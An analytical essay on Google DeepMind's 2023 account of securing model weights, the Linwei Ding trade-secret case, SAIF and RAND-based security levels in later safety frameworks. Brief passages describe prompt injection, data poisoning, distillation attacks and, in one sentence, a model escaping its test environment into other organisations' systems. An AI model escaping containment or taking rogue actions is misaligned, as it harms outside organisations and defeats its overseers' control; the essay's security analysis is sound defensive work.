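# Google DeepMind's October 2023 policy on security and the protection of model weights

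## The UK request and what Google DeepMind's security section said

On 27 October 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, published an account of its safety practices. The UK government had asked leading AI developers to describe theirs ahead of an international summit. One section, "Security Controls including Securing Model Weights", covers how Google protects its AI models against theft and tampering. This 2023 security section mostly describes defences that Google already ran across the whole company. The document has a few sentences about plans for more powerful models, and the most specific of these are in a different section, on how safeguards should grow with a model's capabilities.

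### Model weights and their theft

A language model turns an input into an output through a vast number of multiplications and additions. The model weights are the learned numbers used in that arithmetic. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A model can have billions or even trillions of weights, according to researchers from the US institute RAND quoted by SecurityWeek, a trade publication. The weights are stored in one or more files, which contain most of what the developer paid for.

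In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the layout of the network. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An attacker may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

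Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. A developer who offers a model through a website can refuse requests, keep logs, ban customers or switch the model off, but only while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Anyone with a copy can run it elsewhere and train it further until it no longer refuses anything. The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) says that openly released models cannot be recalled, and that users may be able to remove their safeguards and add dangerous capabilities. It warns that safeguards are just as easy to remove after a leak or a theft. Copies also cost almost nothing to make, so catching the thief does not help much once the file has spread. RAND counted one clear and irreversible leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and a second that arguably qualifies, citing press reports about Meta's language model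 in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Model weights are fairly practical to defend. The weights of a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or beyond the most advanced level of its time, run to terabytes. Their size makes it easier to notice or block exfiltration, the copying of the file out of the developer's control. As RAND pointed out, most people who work with a model also don't need to read the whole file, so the developer can give them an interface that resists copying. Research know-how is harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrasted weights with techniques and design ideas, which are held in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. A policy on weights can therefore specify who may read the file, where copies may exist and how much data may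 leave the building.

### The summit and the September request

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK Government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, was to consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier of development, and how international action could reduce them. About 150 representatives attended, according to the summary the UK Government issued as chair. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared understanding about the risks of AI.

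The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) lists the five objectives ministers set for the meeting. The third was to work out what measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, and these were published together on 27 October, according to the UK Government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The press release lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's index of the policies also includes Inflection.

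The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas of the request. One is "security controls including securing model weights", so Google DeepMind took its heading from the government. Google DeepMind's introduction mentions seven areas, but its document covers all nine, with two merged into one part, and adds a part on beneficial uses of AI. After the summit, a minister told Parliament that publication had put the companies' positions on record "to enable public scrutiny" (*Update on the AI Safety Summit*, UK Parliament, 2023), so it seems fair to ask how much scrutiny the text allows.

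Google had by then already made a promise about weights. On 21 July 2023 it was one of seven companies that agreed to a set of voluntary commitments with the US government. The third of these, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threat, the risk that an employee or contractor with legitimate access steals or sabotages something. It applies to unreleased weights and comes with some detail:

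- Only people whose job requires it should have access to the weights.
- The company should run a programme to detect insider threats, as strong as the one that protects its most valuable trade secrets.
- Staff should store the weights, and work with them, in an "appropriately secure environment".

The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The White House named Google's PaLM 2 among the existing models used for comparison, so in effect Google had made a promise about its next model. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien questioned how much force such commitments would have without legislation. They also found no detail on how companies would decide when to release weights on purpose.

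### Existing practice in the security section

The quotations here come from an unofficial plaintext copy of Google DeepMind's answer, which AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, collected on 22 September 2024. The copy may lack footnotes and tables, and the official version may have changed since then.

Google DeepMind (2023) began its description of current defences by saying that it develops, trains and stores its models on Google's infrastructure. Central security teams and a separate organisation for security, safety and reliability support the models there. The models therefore have the same protections as the rest of Google's data. This is an advantage over a start-up, which would have to build or rent the same defences.

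The section also claimed that Google was the first to introduce zero trust, a design in which the system checks every request for access, even one from inside the company's network, and "fuzzing at scale", which means feeding programs masses of malformed input to expose their bugs. Zero trust matters for weights because an intruder who has taken over one employee's laptop should not be able to reach the model storage from there. But Google's having pioneered the design some years earlier is little evidence of which systems it covered in 2023, or how strictly. Google DeepMind added that all development, including machine learning, has "the strongest security and privacy guarantees", but gave no standard for measuring this.

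The passages about people and teams are more informative. A Detection & Response team monitors all Google products, services and infrastructure around the clock, handing work between time zones, and a dedicated team deals with insider threat and abuse. Several red teams look for weaknesses in products, services and infrastructure by attacking them with the company's permission. The document's evaluation section also describes AI Red Teams that probe Google DeepMind's leading models and the products that use them. Other security staff review plans for networks and services, run penetration tests and watch the networks for suspicious activity. Employees receive training in security practices, some of it specific to machine learning.

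The wording on outside checks is looser. The security teams carry out routine evaluations and audits, which "can involve" outside experts. This shows that Google sometimes hired outsiders, but not how often, for which systems, against what standard, or whether any of them examined the storage of model weights.

Google DeepMind handled vulnerabilities in ordinary software separately from those in models. Google records software flaws centrally, including how long each fix took and how it turned out, and the team that owns the affected code must fix them. For model flaws that lie outside the code, engineers with machine-learning expertise propose and design countermeasures. The section's two examples are access-control weaknesses and membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Weights could leak through an access-control weakness, but for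 this second group the section doesn't mention central tracking, an owner or the time taken to fix the problem.

The last of the existing practices is the bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Participants include well-known specialists in machine-learning security. They use their own resources and have the same access as any user, so they could find a route to the weights but cannot test what a malicious employee could do. Elsewhere in the document, Google DeepMind wrote that Google had expanded the programme to cover AI systems, and linked this to a separate White House commitment on reporting vulnerabilities.

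This is all Google's own account of its security, and the text includes no test results or coverage figures. The official page may have offered somewhat more support, because the plaintext copy has lost its hyperlinks and at least one sentence, on tracking vulnerabilities, originally pointed to a further explanation. A reader in 2023 could take the account as a credible outline of a large company's security department, but had no way to tell how well that department protected any particular file.

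### Intentions

Near the start of the security section, Google DeepMind predicted that as frontier models grow more powerful, people will make more attempts to "disrupt, degrade, deceive, and steal them", and gave this as its reason for building on the existing approach. At the end, it said it planned to "develop on SAIF" (the Secure AI Framework, Google's conceptual approach to securing AI systems) with frontier models in mind, to help the whole industry prepare. Better shared guidance is worth having, but Google could fully keep this promise to work on a framework without changing how it stores its own weights.

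The more pertinent passages are in the part on capability scaling, where Google DeepMind wrote that it was building on its current defences to "harden guardrails against potential exfiltration of model weights" that would be open to serious misuse. The sentence uses the present tense to describe work under way and appears in a list of things the company was "actively exploring". It does not specify which guardrails, or what they would look like once hardened. A little further on, Google DeepMind explained that strong information security is often critical for a model open to serious misuse, so that models with dangerous capabilities do not "irreversibly proliferate".

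It also sketched a procedure that could have tied security to risk. Before training, staff would place a model in a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving some margin for error. During training, they would check that it was not doing much better than predicted, and models in certain categories might receive extra safeguards. After training, the safeguards for the initial category would apply, and a team that wanted to relax them would have to go to an expert committee. Possible safeguards for the riskier categories included "strict information security".

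This order makes sense because weights can be stolen from the first day of training, so sorting models only at release would be too late. The default is also cautious, because the committee's role is to loosen safeguards, and a model keeps them until someone has made the case for loosening them. Google DeepMind presented this as one approach it was exploring, and did not define the boundaries between the categories or describe what strict security would involve.

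The two governments and the company also defined the frontier differently. The UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Google DeepMind used "frontier" for an expected "next generation" of models, and thought current models were unlikely to need the new methods. Its intentions for protecting weights therefore applied to models it had not yet released, much like the American commitment of July.

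### A heading about weights

The 2023 security section uses the word "weights" in its heading but not in its body, which refers to models, systems, products, services and infrastructure. The section mentions theft once, in the prediction about future attacks.

As a result, readers can't tell from the section whether Google treated the weights of an advanced model differently from any other confidential data. Of the three details in the July commitment, the insider-threat team addresses one in general terms, and storage on Google's infrastructure arguably addresses another. The body of the section has no statement about the third, limiting access to staff whose jobs require it. The closest it comes is zero trust, but that is a way of enforcing access rules, whether the rules are strict or generous.

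None of this shows that the controls were missing, since Google may well have restricted access to weights and chosen not to describe how. The government's paper allowed for this by suggesting that companies might share the cybersecurity measures used in model development directly with security agencies. RAND also accepted that organisations hold some information about their security that they can't responsibly publish. But it was concerned that when a theft could harm people outside the company, a security team's private judgment of the risk affects them too, so outsiders need some way to understand what the measures achieve.

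### The government's eight practices

On the day the companies' policies appeared, the UK Government published its own paper listing possible safety practices, eight of them under the same security heading. Officials called the paper a "potential menu" and said it was not policy that companies had to enact. Google DeepMind was responding to the September letter, and it broke no rule by leaving an item out. The comparison below shows how much of the field the 2023 security section covered.

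| Government practice | Coverage | What the section contains, and what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cybersecurity across AI systems, infrastructure and supply chains | Partly addressed | Central teams, red teams, penetration tests; nothing on suppliers |
| Know and protect AI assets, including training data and weights | Partly addressed | Models stored on Google infrastructure; no inventory, version control or specific treatment of weights |
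| Keep up with security risks, including new threats to AI | Addressed | Staff training, threat assessment, engineers with machine-learning expertise |
| Incident plans that cover AI | Partly addressed | Round-the-clock response team; no plan for AI incidents such as stolen weights |
| Ongoing monitoring of system behaviour | Partly addressed | Monitoring of networks and services; nothing on logging model inputs or watching for changes in a model's performance |
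| Help users to use AI securely | Partly addressed | "Secure by default" as an aim of SAIF, a channel for bug reports; no guidance to users on risks |
| Risk management across physical, personnel and cyber security | Not addressed | No physical security, ranking of assets or risk register |
| Personnel controls against insider risk | Partly addressed | Dedicated team and training; no screening, role-based assessment or board-level responsibility |

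Some of these grades would be higher if they covered the whole document. Elsewhere in it, Google DeepMind described a data team that catalogues training data and controls access to it, and the documentation that Google gives to cloud customers. The seventh row is the most debatable, since Google plainly did manage cyber risk. But the government had in mind a single process in which a company ranks its assets, lists the threats to each and plans physical, personnel and technical defences together. For model weights, this would mean considering that a person might physically remove the files from a data centre, which the section does not discuss.

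### Attackers, triggers, dates and audits

Google DeepMind expected attempts to steal its models but did not say who might make them. Defences that stop a criminal gang may fail against a foreign intelligence service, so saying that models are secure means little without saying against whom. The threat from states was publicly known in 2023. Ee and O'Brien noted that senior US officials had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. RAND later observed that discussions about commercial companies often leave out high-priority operations by states, and argued that AI developers have to consider them. Google DeepMind could have named a class of attacker while revealing very little about its defences.

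The section also lacks a trigger, meaning a finding about a model that would oblige the company to tighten security. Under the approach described in the government's paper, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, defines them so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, and commits to particular safeguards at each. Google DeepMind's risk categories were a step toward this but had no thresholds. Such thresholds soon became normal. The first edition of the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, found them in every policy it examined. By then Google DeepMind had set its own, in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024.

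Google DeepMind set no deadline for its work on exfiltration or for developing SAIF. The closest it came was in the introduction, where it said it expected to make progress on its preparations "in the months and years ahead". That timetable is so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether Google DeepMind had kept its promise.

Google DeepMind also did not publish results from the audits it mentioned. The government's paper had proposed high-level summaries of risk assessments and safeguards, with sensitive details removed. Nobody was asking for a full report on weaknesses in Google's defences, which would help attackers. For the storage of weights, a summary could have given the date of the last outside test, the kind of attacker the testers imitated and whether the testers reached the files.

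## How Google's infrastructure and SAIF were meant to protect weights

Google DeepMind kept its models on Google's infrastructure, so the value of the 2023 security section depends on how that infrastructure would protect a single weight file. Google has described its company-wide defences in technical papers, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, gives a fuller list of security measures. The list is also more specific than anything Google DeepMind wrote in 2023. Prosecutors had a reason to describe Google's security generously, since US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

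### A weight file inside Google

According to the indictment, Google limited certain sensitive information, including the designs at issue in the case, to staff whose job duties related to it. The White House commitment of July 2023 called for the same rule for unreleased weights, but the security section left it out. Google probably did apply the rule to weights, which are worth at least as much as the designs, but prosecutors had no reason to mention weights. How much such a rule restricts access depends on how broadly the company defines what a job requires. Ding wrote software that helped GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, work efficiently. For that work, Google gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported.

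Zero trust applies when the employee tries to use that permission. Google's engineers described their version, BeyondCorp, in a series of papers from 2014 onward. In the older design, a laptop could reach many internal systems just because it was on the office network. Under BeyondCorp, a request goes through a gateway that checks the person's identity, the device and its condition, and whether that person may use that system from that device. Prosecutors confirmed part of this, saying that Google authenticated each device before letting it onto the corporate network and required all staff to use two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. These checks would probably stop a thief with a stolen password, but they are designed to let through an authorised employee on a company laptop.

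Programs, however, read the weights more often than people do. A training program saves them, a testing program loads them, and a chatbot service holds copies in the memory of many machines. An engineer without permission to read the file could try to change one of these programs so that it sends a copy elsewhere. Google's defence against this is Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the system that runs programs in its data centres. When someone deploys a program, the check can confirm that Google built it from code in the company's own repository and that a second engineer reviewed the code. This establishes where the program came from but not that it is harmless, so a careless reviewer or two engineers working together could defeat the check. Google did not indicate in the 2023 section how strictly it applied the check to programs that load weights.

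Google also encrypts stored data, so someone who stole a disk from a data centre should be unable to read the weights on it. But a program has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption in storage doesn't protect them from a thief who controls that program.

If the file did start to move, Google would have to notice. The indictment has the best public description of how it might:

- A data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of the network.
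- Google logged employees' activity, including uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.
- A database combined door-badge records, login addresses and two-factor logs, and both automated tools and human analysts searched it for signs of malicious activity.
- If an account connected from one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another, the system produced an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerted the security team.
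- Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran.

Terabytes of weights should stand out in a system like this far more than a few documents would. Its usefulness depends largely on which transfers count as "certain" ones and how soon somebody reads the logs. Reading them months later can still help convict a thief, but it won't recover the weights.

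Red teams could test this whole chain by starting from an ordinary employee's laptop and trying to reach the file. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI Red Team that imitates attackers who might target AI systems, using intelligence about real attackers. A separate content team tries to get harmful output from the models. The report counts more than 150 exercises by the content team but gives no figure for the security team. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) counts over 350 exercises by the content team in 2025 alone. Those exercises test what a model will produce for a user, so the totals don't measure whether someone can copy it.

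The 2023 section made clear that bug hunters have only the access of an ordinary user. That can be enough to find some leaks of weights. In 2024 a group that included Google DeepMind researchers recovered one complete layer of weights from each of two small OpenAI models by sending queries, for under $20, though the attack could not recover the other layers. Outsiders can't test the badge system, the review of code or the honesty of staff.

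By February 2025, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace were also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor can grant this certification without anyone testing the security by trying to steal a model, so it provides little evidence of how well Google protects its weights.

### The six elements of SAIF

Google introduced the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023, nearly five months before the summit. It is advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it contains no measurable standard that Google itself had to meet. Some of its six elements are much more relevant to weight theft than others.

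| SAIF element | What it involves | Bearing on weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Expand strong security foundations to AI | Extend existing protections, such as access control, to AI systems; adapt old defences to new attacks | Direct; also covers malicious prompts |
| Extend detection and response | Watch the inputs and outputs of AI systems for anomalies; use threat intelligence | Partial; mostly catches misuse of a running model |
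| Automate defences | Use AI to respond to attacks faster and at larger scale | Indirect |
| Harmonise controls across platforms | Apply the same protections in every tool and product | Direct; a copy in a weakly protected tool is the easiest to steal |
| Adapt controls through feedback | Test continuously, run red team exercises, retrain models in response to attacks | Slight; mainly concerns malicious prompts and poisoned data |
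| Put AI risks in their business context | Assess risk from end to end, including where data came from and how the system behaves in use | Indirect |

Stealing model weights is mostly a familiar security problem, and the defences are the ones companies already use for source code and customer records. Much of what was new in SAIF concerns attacks that have no close equivalent in ordinary software. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Neither attack requires a copy of the weights, and a company could defend well against both while leaving its weights badly protected.

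Google's later account of how it used SAIF has a similar slant. In the February 2025 report, Google named model exfiltration as one of the new risks it used the framework to reduce, along with data poisoning and "rogue actions", which are harmful things a model does through the tools it controls. Google said, for example, that it filtered inputs and outputs to counter prompt injection and trained models to resist it. It also cleaned data, restricted access and checked that data and models were intact to counter poisoning. It gave no example for exfiltration in that passage, but pointed readers to a full list of controls published elsewhere.

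### The promise to develop SAIF

Google carried out its plan to develop SAIF for the wider industry. It published a map of the risks to AI systems, which shows where in development each risk arises and which controls apply. The map lists model exfiltration as a separate risk. Google also released the SAIF Risk Self Assessment, a questionnaire that gives organisations a list of their risks and suggested fixes. By February 2025, 19,000 security professionals had taken it, though that figure doesn't measure how many changed their security practices as a result.

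In 2024 Google and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI, which funds research, shares advice and builds open-source security tools under the standards body OASIS Open. The founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, several of them among Google's closest rivals. In its answers to an OECD questionnaire, Google (2025) called the coalition SAIF's "first major milestone". In October 2025 Google gave the coalition the data behind the risk map and announced SAIF 2.0, which added guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

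The framework thus grew toward agents and shared tools, a sensible response to what companies were building by then. Google's February 2026 report has the same emphasis and describes in detail how its Chrome browser keeps an agent from following instructions hidden in web pages. But the 2023 document had tied SAIF's development to frontier models, and outsiders learned very little from these additions about how Google stored its own frontier models.

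The OECD questionnaire asked Google how it protected its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights", and what controls governed the places where staff stored and used them. In April 2025 Google repeated its 2023 text almost word for word and again didn't say who could access the weights. When asked whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, Google said yes and again mentioned the dedicated team. Prosecutors had by then made public much more about Google's internal controls, so secrecy doesn't seem to fully explain why Google gave so little detail.

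### The Linwei Ding case

The insider-threat team is the only part of the 2023 account that outsiders can compare with a documented theft. Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the superseding indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's earlier *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500.

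The trade secrets in the case concerned the hardware and software used to train and run models, not model weights. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets listed in the first indictment included specifications for two generations of the chips.

Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its arrest announcement, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, that this got the files past Google's data loss prevention systems. Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese start-up had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and one of its documents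 said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. He didn't mention the earlier files or the two companies. Meanwhile, a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the door of a Google building in the United States, at Ding's request, to make it look as if Ding was working there.

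Ding resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched the history of his network activity and discovered the uploads of 2022 and 2023 only after learning this. Security staff collected his laptop on 4 January 2024, three days before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

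A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after he had signed the statement about deleting it.

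On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and restitution of more than $189,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported $2,500. By October Ding was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned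 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google DeepMind claimed in October 2023 that Google monitored its systems around the clock and had a team for insider threats. Both claims may well have been true despite the Ding case. Investigators could reconstruct a year of uploads from the logs, and an investigator reached Ding within six days of a new upload in December. But Google's monitoring had missed the main theft, in which Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to an account on Google's own cloud service. That theft had ended nearly six months before Google DeepMind published its account on 27 October, and Google still didn't know about it then.

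Detection may have been quicker in December because the monitoring had improved, because Ding had been less careful, or because uploading from China attracted attention. The indictment doesn't explain what raised the alarm, so we can't tell from this case whether the monitoring had improved.

The Ding case is even weaker evidence about weights, because nobody can paste terabytes of numbers into a notes application, and a transfer that large should set off different alarms. It is still relevant because Ding never had to break in. He had a valid account and a work laptop, so device checks and two-factor authentication did not stop him, and monitoring was the main technical defence left. The three weeks between the interview and the full search of his history would also matter more for weights. The FBI could search Ding's home and accounts for the files, but a stolen model could have spread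 to any number of machines by then.

### Risks that guarding the file leaves open

A competitor can get part of the value of a model without obtaining its weights. In a technique called distillation, it sends the model many prompts and trains its own model to give similar answers. The imitation is usually weaker than the original but costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Storage controls don't prevent this, because the imitator uses the same service as any customer. The developer has to spot suspicious patterns of use, limit the number of queries or show less of the model's reasoning, and each of these can inconvenience honest users too. In February 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group reported such attempts on Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the model's reasoning.

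Access controls on the weights file would also not help if the model itself caused a breach, for instance by getting out of its test environment and into other organisations' systems.

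## Security levels for model weights, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023, Google DeepMind was still exploring how to match security to a model's risk. It published its first written rules on 17 May 2024, in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company has revised them three times since, and every version refers to RAND's scale of security levels.

### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should probably stop the matching group and all weaker ones. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

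| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, malicious employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
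| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level has a goal (the attacker it should stop) and a benchmark (a list of measures). RAND drew up the lists with the help of 32 experts and offered them as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

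The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for Google's rules. RAND did not include insiders among the attackers that SL2 should stop, even though it considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Until April 2026, Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could help people build weapons or attack computer systems.

### Version 1.0: who can open the file

Google DeepMind organised the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. One CCL in version 1.0 was the ability to let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks. Google DeepMind planned to test its models regularly to get some warning before a model reached a threshold.

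For the weights, version 1.0 had its own scale, which mostly restricted what Google's developers could do:

- **Level 0**, the status quo, meant standard industry controls such as multi-factor authentication and basic limits on access.
- **Level 1** limited access to the raw files of the most valuable models and separated models in development from those in use.
- **Level 2** stopped people outside the core research team from reading the weights on their own authority, with exceptions for business need.
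- **Level 3** required developers who still had that access to use hardened workstations with extra logging.
- **Level 4** generally kept the weights away from people altogether. It relied on confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while a program is using it.

Google DeepMind had not yet decided which security level belonged to which CCL, so a model could reach a CCL without the framework specifying how strongly to protect it. But under version 1.0, if a model set off the warning tests before suitable protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a CCL without appropriate security.

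Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, criticised the plan within days in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024). Stein-Perlman was disappointed that the security levels mostly dealt with developers' access to weights, and that some people could still access the weights alone at every level below the top one. Google's existing security was also disappointing to Stein-Perlman, who had assumed the company was already at about level 2 or 3 of its own scale. Stein-Perlman also noted that the document often used "aim" but never used "commit".

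A senior Google DeepMind employee replied in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post that the framework focused on what would increase protection and left out many of RAND's measures because Google already had them. The employee gave two examples from RAND's third level, an insider-threat programme and advanced red-teaming, but added that they didn't personally know the details.

This is a reasonable explanation for the short list, but weak evidence about the security. The Linwei Ding case shows that an insider-threat programme may not catch much. Stein-Perlman had made the related point that whether anyone who can open the weights can also send the file out of the company matters more than how many people can open them. The first two steps above the status quo did little to prevent someone with access from sending the file out.

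### Versions 2.0 and 3.0: a level for each capability

Google DeepMind filled the main gap on 4 February 2025 with version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which replaced the company's own security scale with RAND's and recommended a level for each CCL. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. For CCLs that still exist, the table uses the latest names and definitions. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "ML R&D" for machine learning research and development.

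| CCL | What the model can do | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of attacks on poorly defended organisations | SL2 | dropped | dropped |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
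| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | none | SL2 | SL2+ |
| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| ML R&D automation 1 | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

Google DeepMind called for less protection for a model able to help with biological weapons than for one that speeds up research. It accepted that a leak of the first kind of model could be highly damaging, but reasoned that the people such a model would help most have few resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal it. The thief and the user can be different people, however, which weakens this argument. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them.

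For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind conceded in version 3.0 that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommended only SL2, because it expected automated defences and other adaptation to limit the damage, and thought higher security would slow innovation too much. It published no estimate of the damage or of the effect on innovation.

The research CCLs have higher levels because a thief could use the stolen model to build more powerful ones. Version 3.0 qualified this for the acceleration CCL, because Google DeepMind expected the speed-up to come from models working within larger systems, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. If so, the surrounding code and know-how become more worth stealing, but the framework's levels cover only weights. RAND has since addressed that problem separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal research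 insights and proposed another five-level scale for protecting them.

Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals but not its benchmarks. When it recommends SL3, it means security that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, using whatever measures Google considers suitable. RAND's caution about its lists supports this choice, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But outsiders can't use the SL3 list to check Google's security item by item. The framework introduces its own examples of measures with "may include", which doesn't commit Google to any of them.

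### Version 3.1 and Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for all three misuse CCLs (CBRN, cyber and manipulation) to "Security Level 2+". This is Google DeepMind's own addition to the scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind gave these examples of the extra measures:

- dedicated insider-risk teams
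- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, meaning sealed-off environments, for processing untrusted inputs
- red teams that imitate well-resourced attackers
- active searches for intruders, with incident response around the clock

On paper this is a clear improvement, since SL2 had left out the kind of thief who had stolen from Google. It is harder to tell how much changed inside the company. Google DeepMind had already described a dedicated insider-threat team and round-the-clock response in October 2023. Version 3.1 lists background checks among Google's "baseline controls", and the employee who answered Stein-Perlman in 2024 listed advanced red-teaming as existing practice. At least part of the new level therefore put into writing what Google was already doing. That still has some value,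 because a published standard is harder to drop quietly than a practice.

The new level also requires less than SL3, although RAND designed SL3 for largely the same attackers. In version 3.1, measures to prevent one person from opening the weights alone first appear among the examples for SL3. A company could thus meet SL2+ by vetting and monitoring its staff, while still letting some of them open the weights alone. RAND also wanted technical barriers: fewer people with access, approval by several people for sensitive operations, and interfaces that resist copying.

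### A model that reaches the cyber threshold

Suppose Google tests a new model under version 3.1 and finds that it has reached cyber uplift level 1. Ideally, an earlier model has already crossed an alert threshold set slightly below the CCL, and staff have prepared a response plan. Google should now protect the weights at SL2+, both for further development and for release. The exact measures may still be undecided, because Google DeepMind wrote that it might choose them only when a model reaches the CCL. That could be late for measures that require new hardware or changes to a data centre.

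Before releasing the model to the public, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but it doesn't identify this body. The security test is even vaguer about who decides, since it depends on what "we" assess to be adequate.

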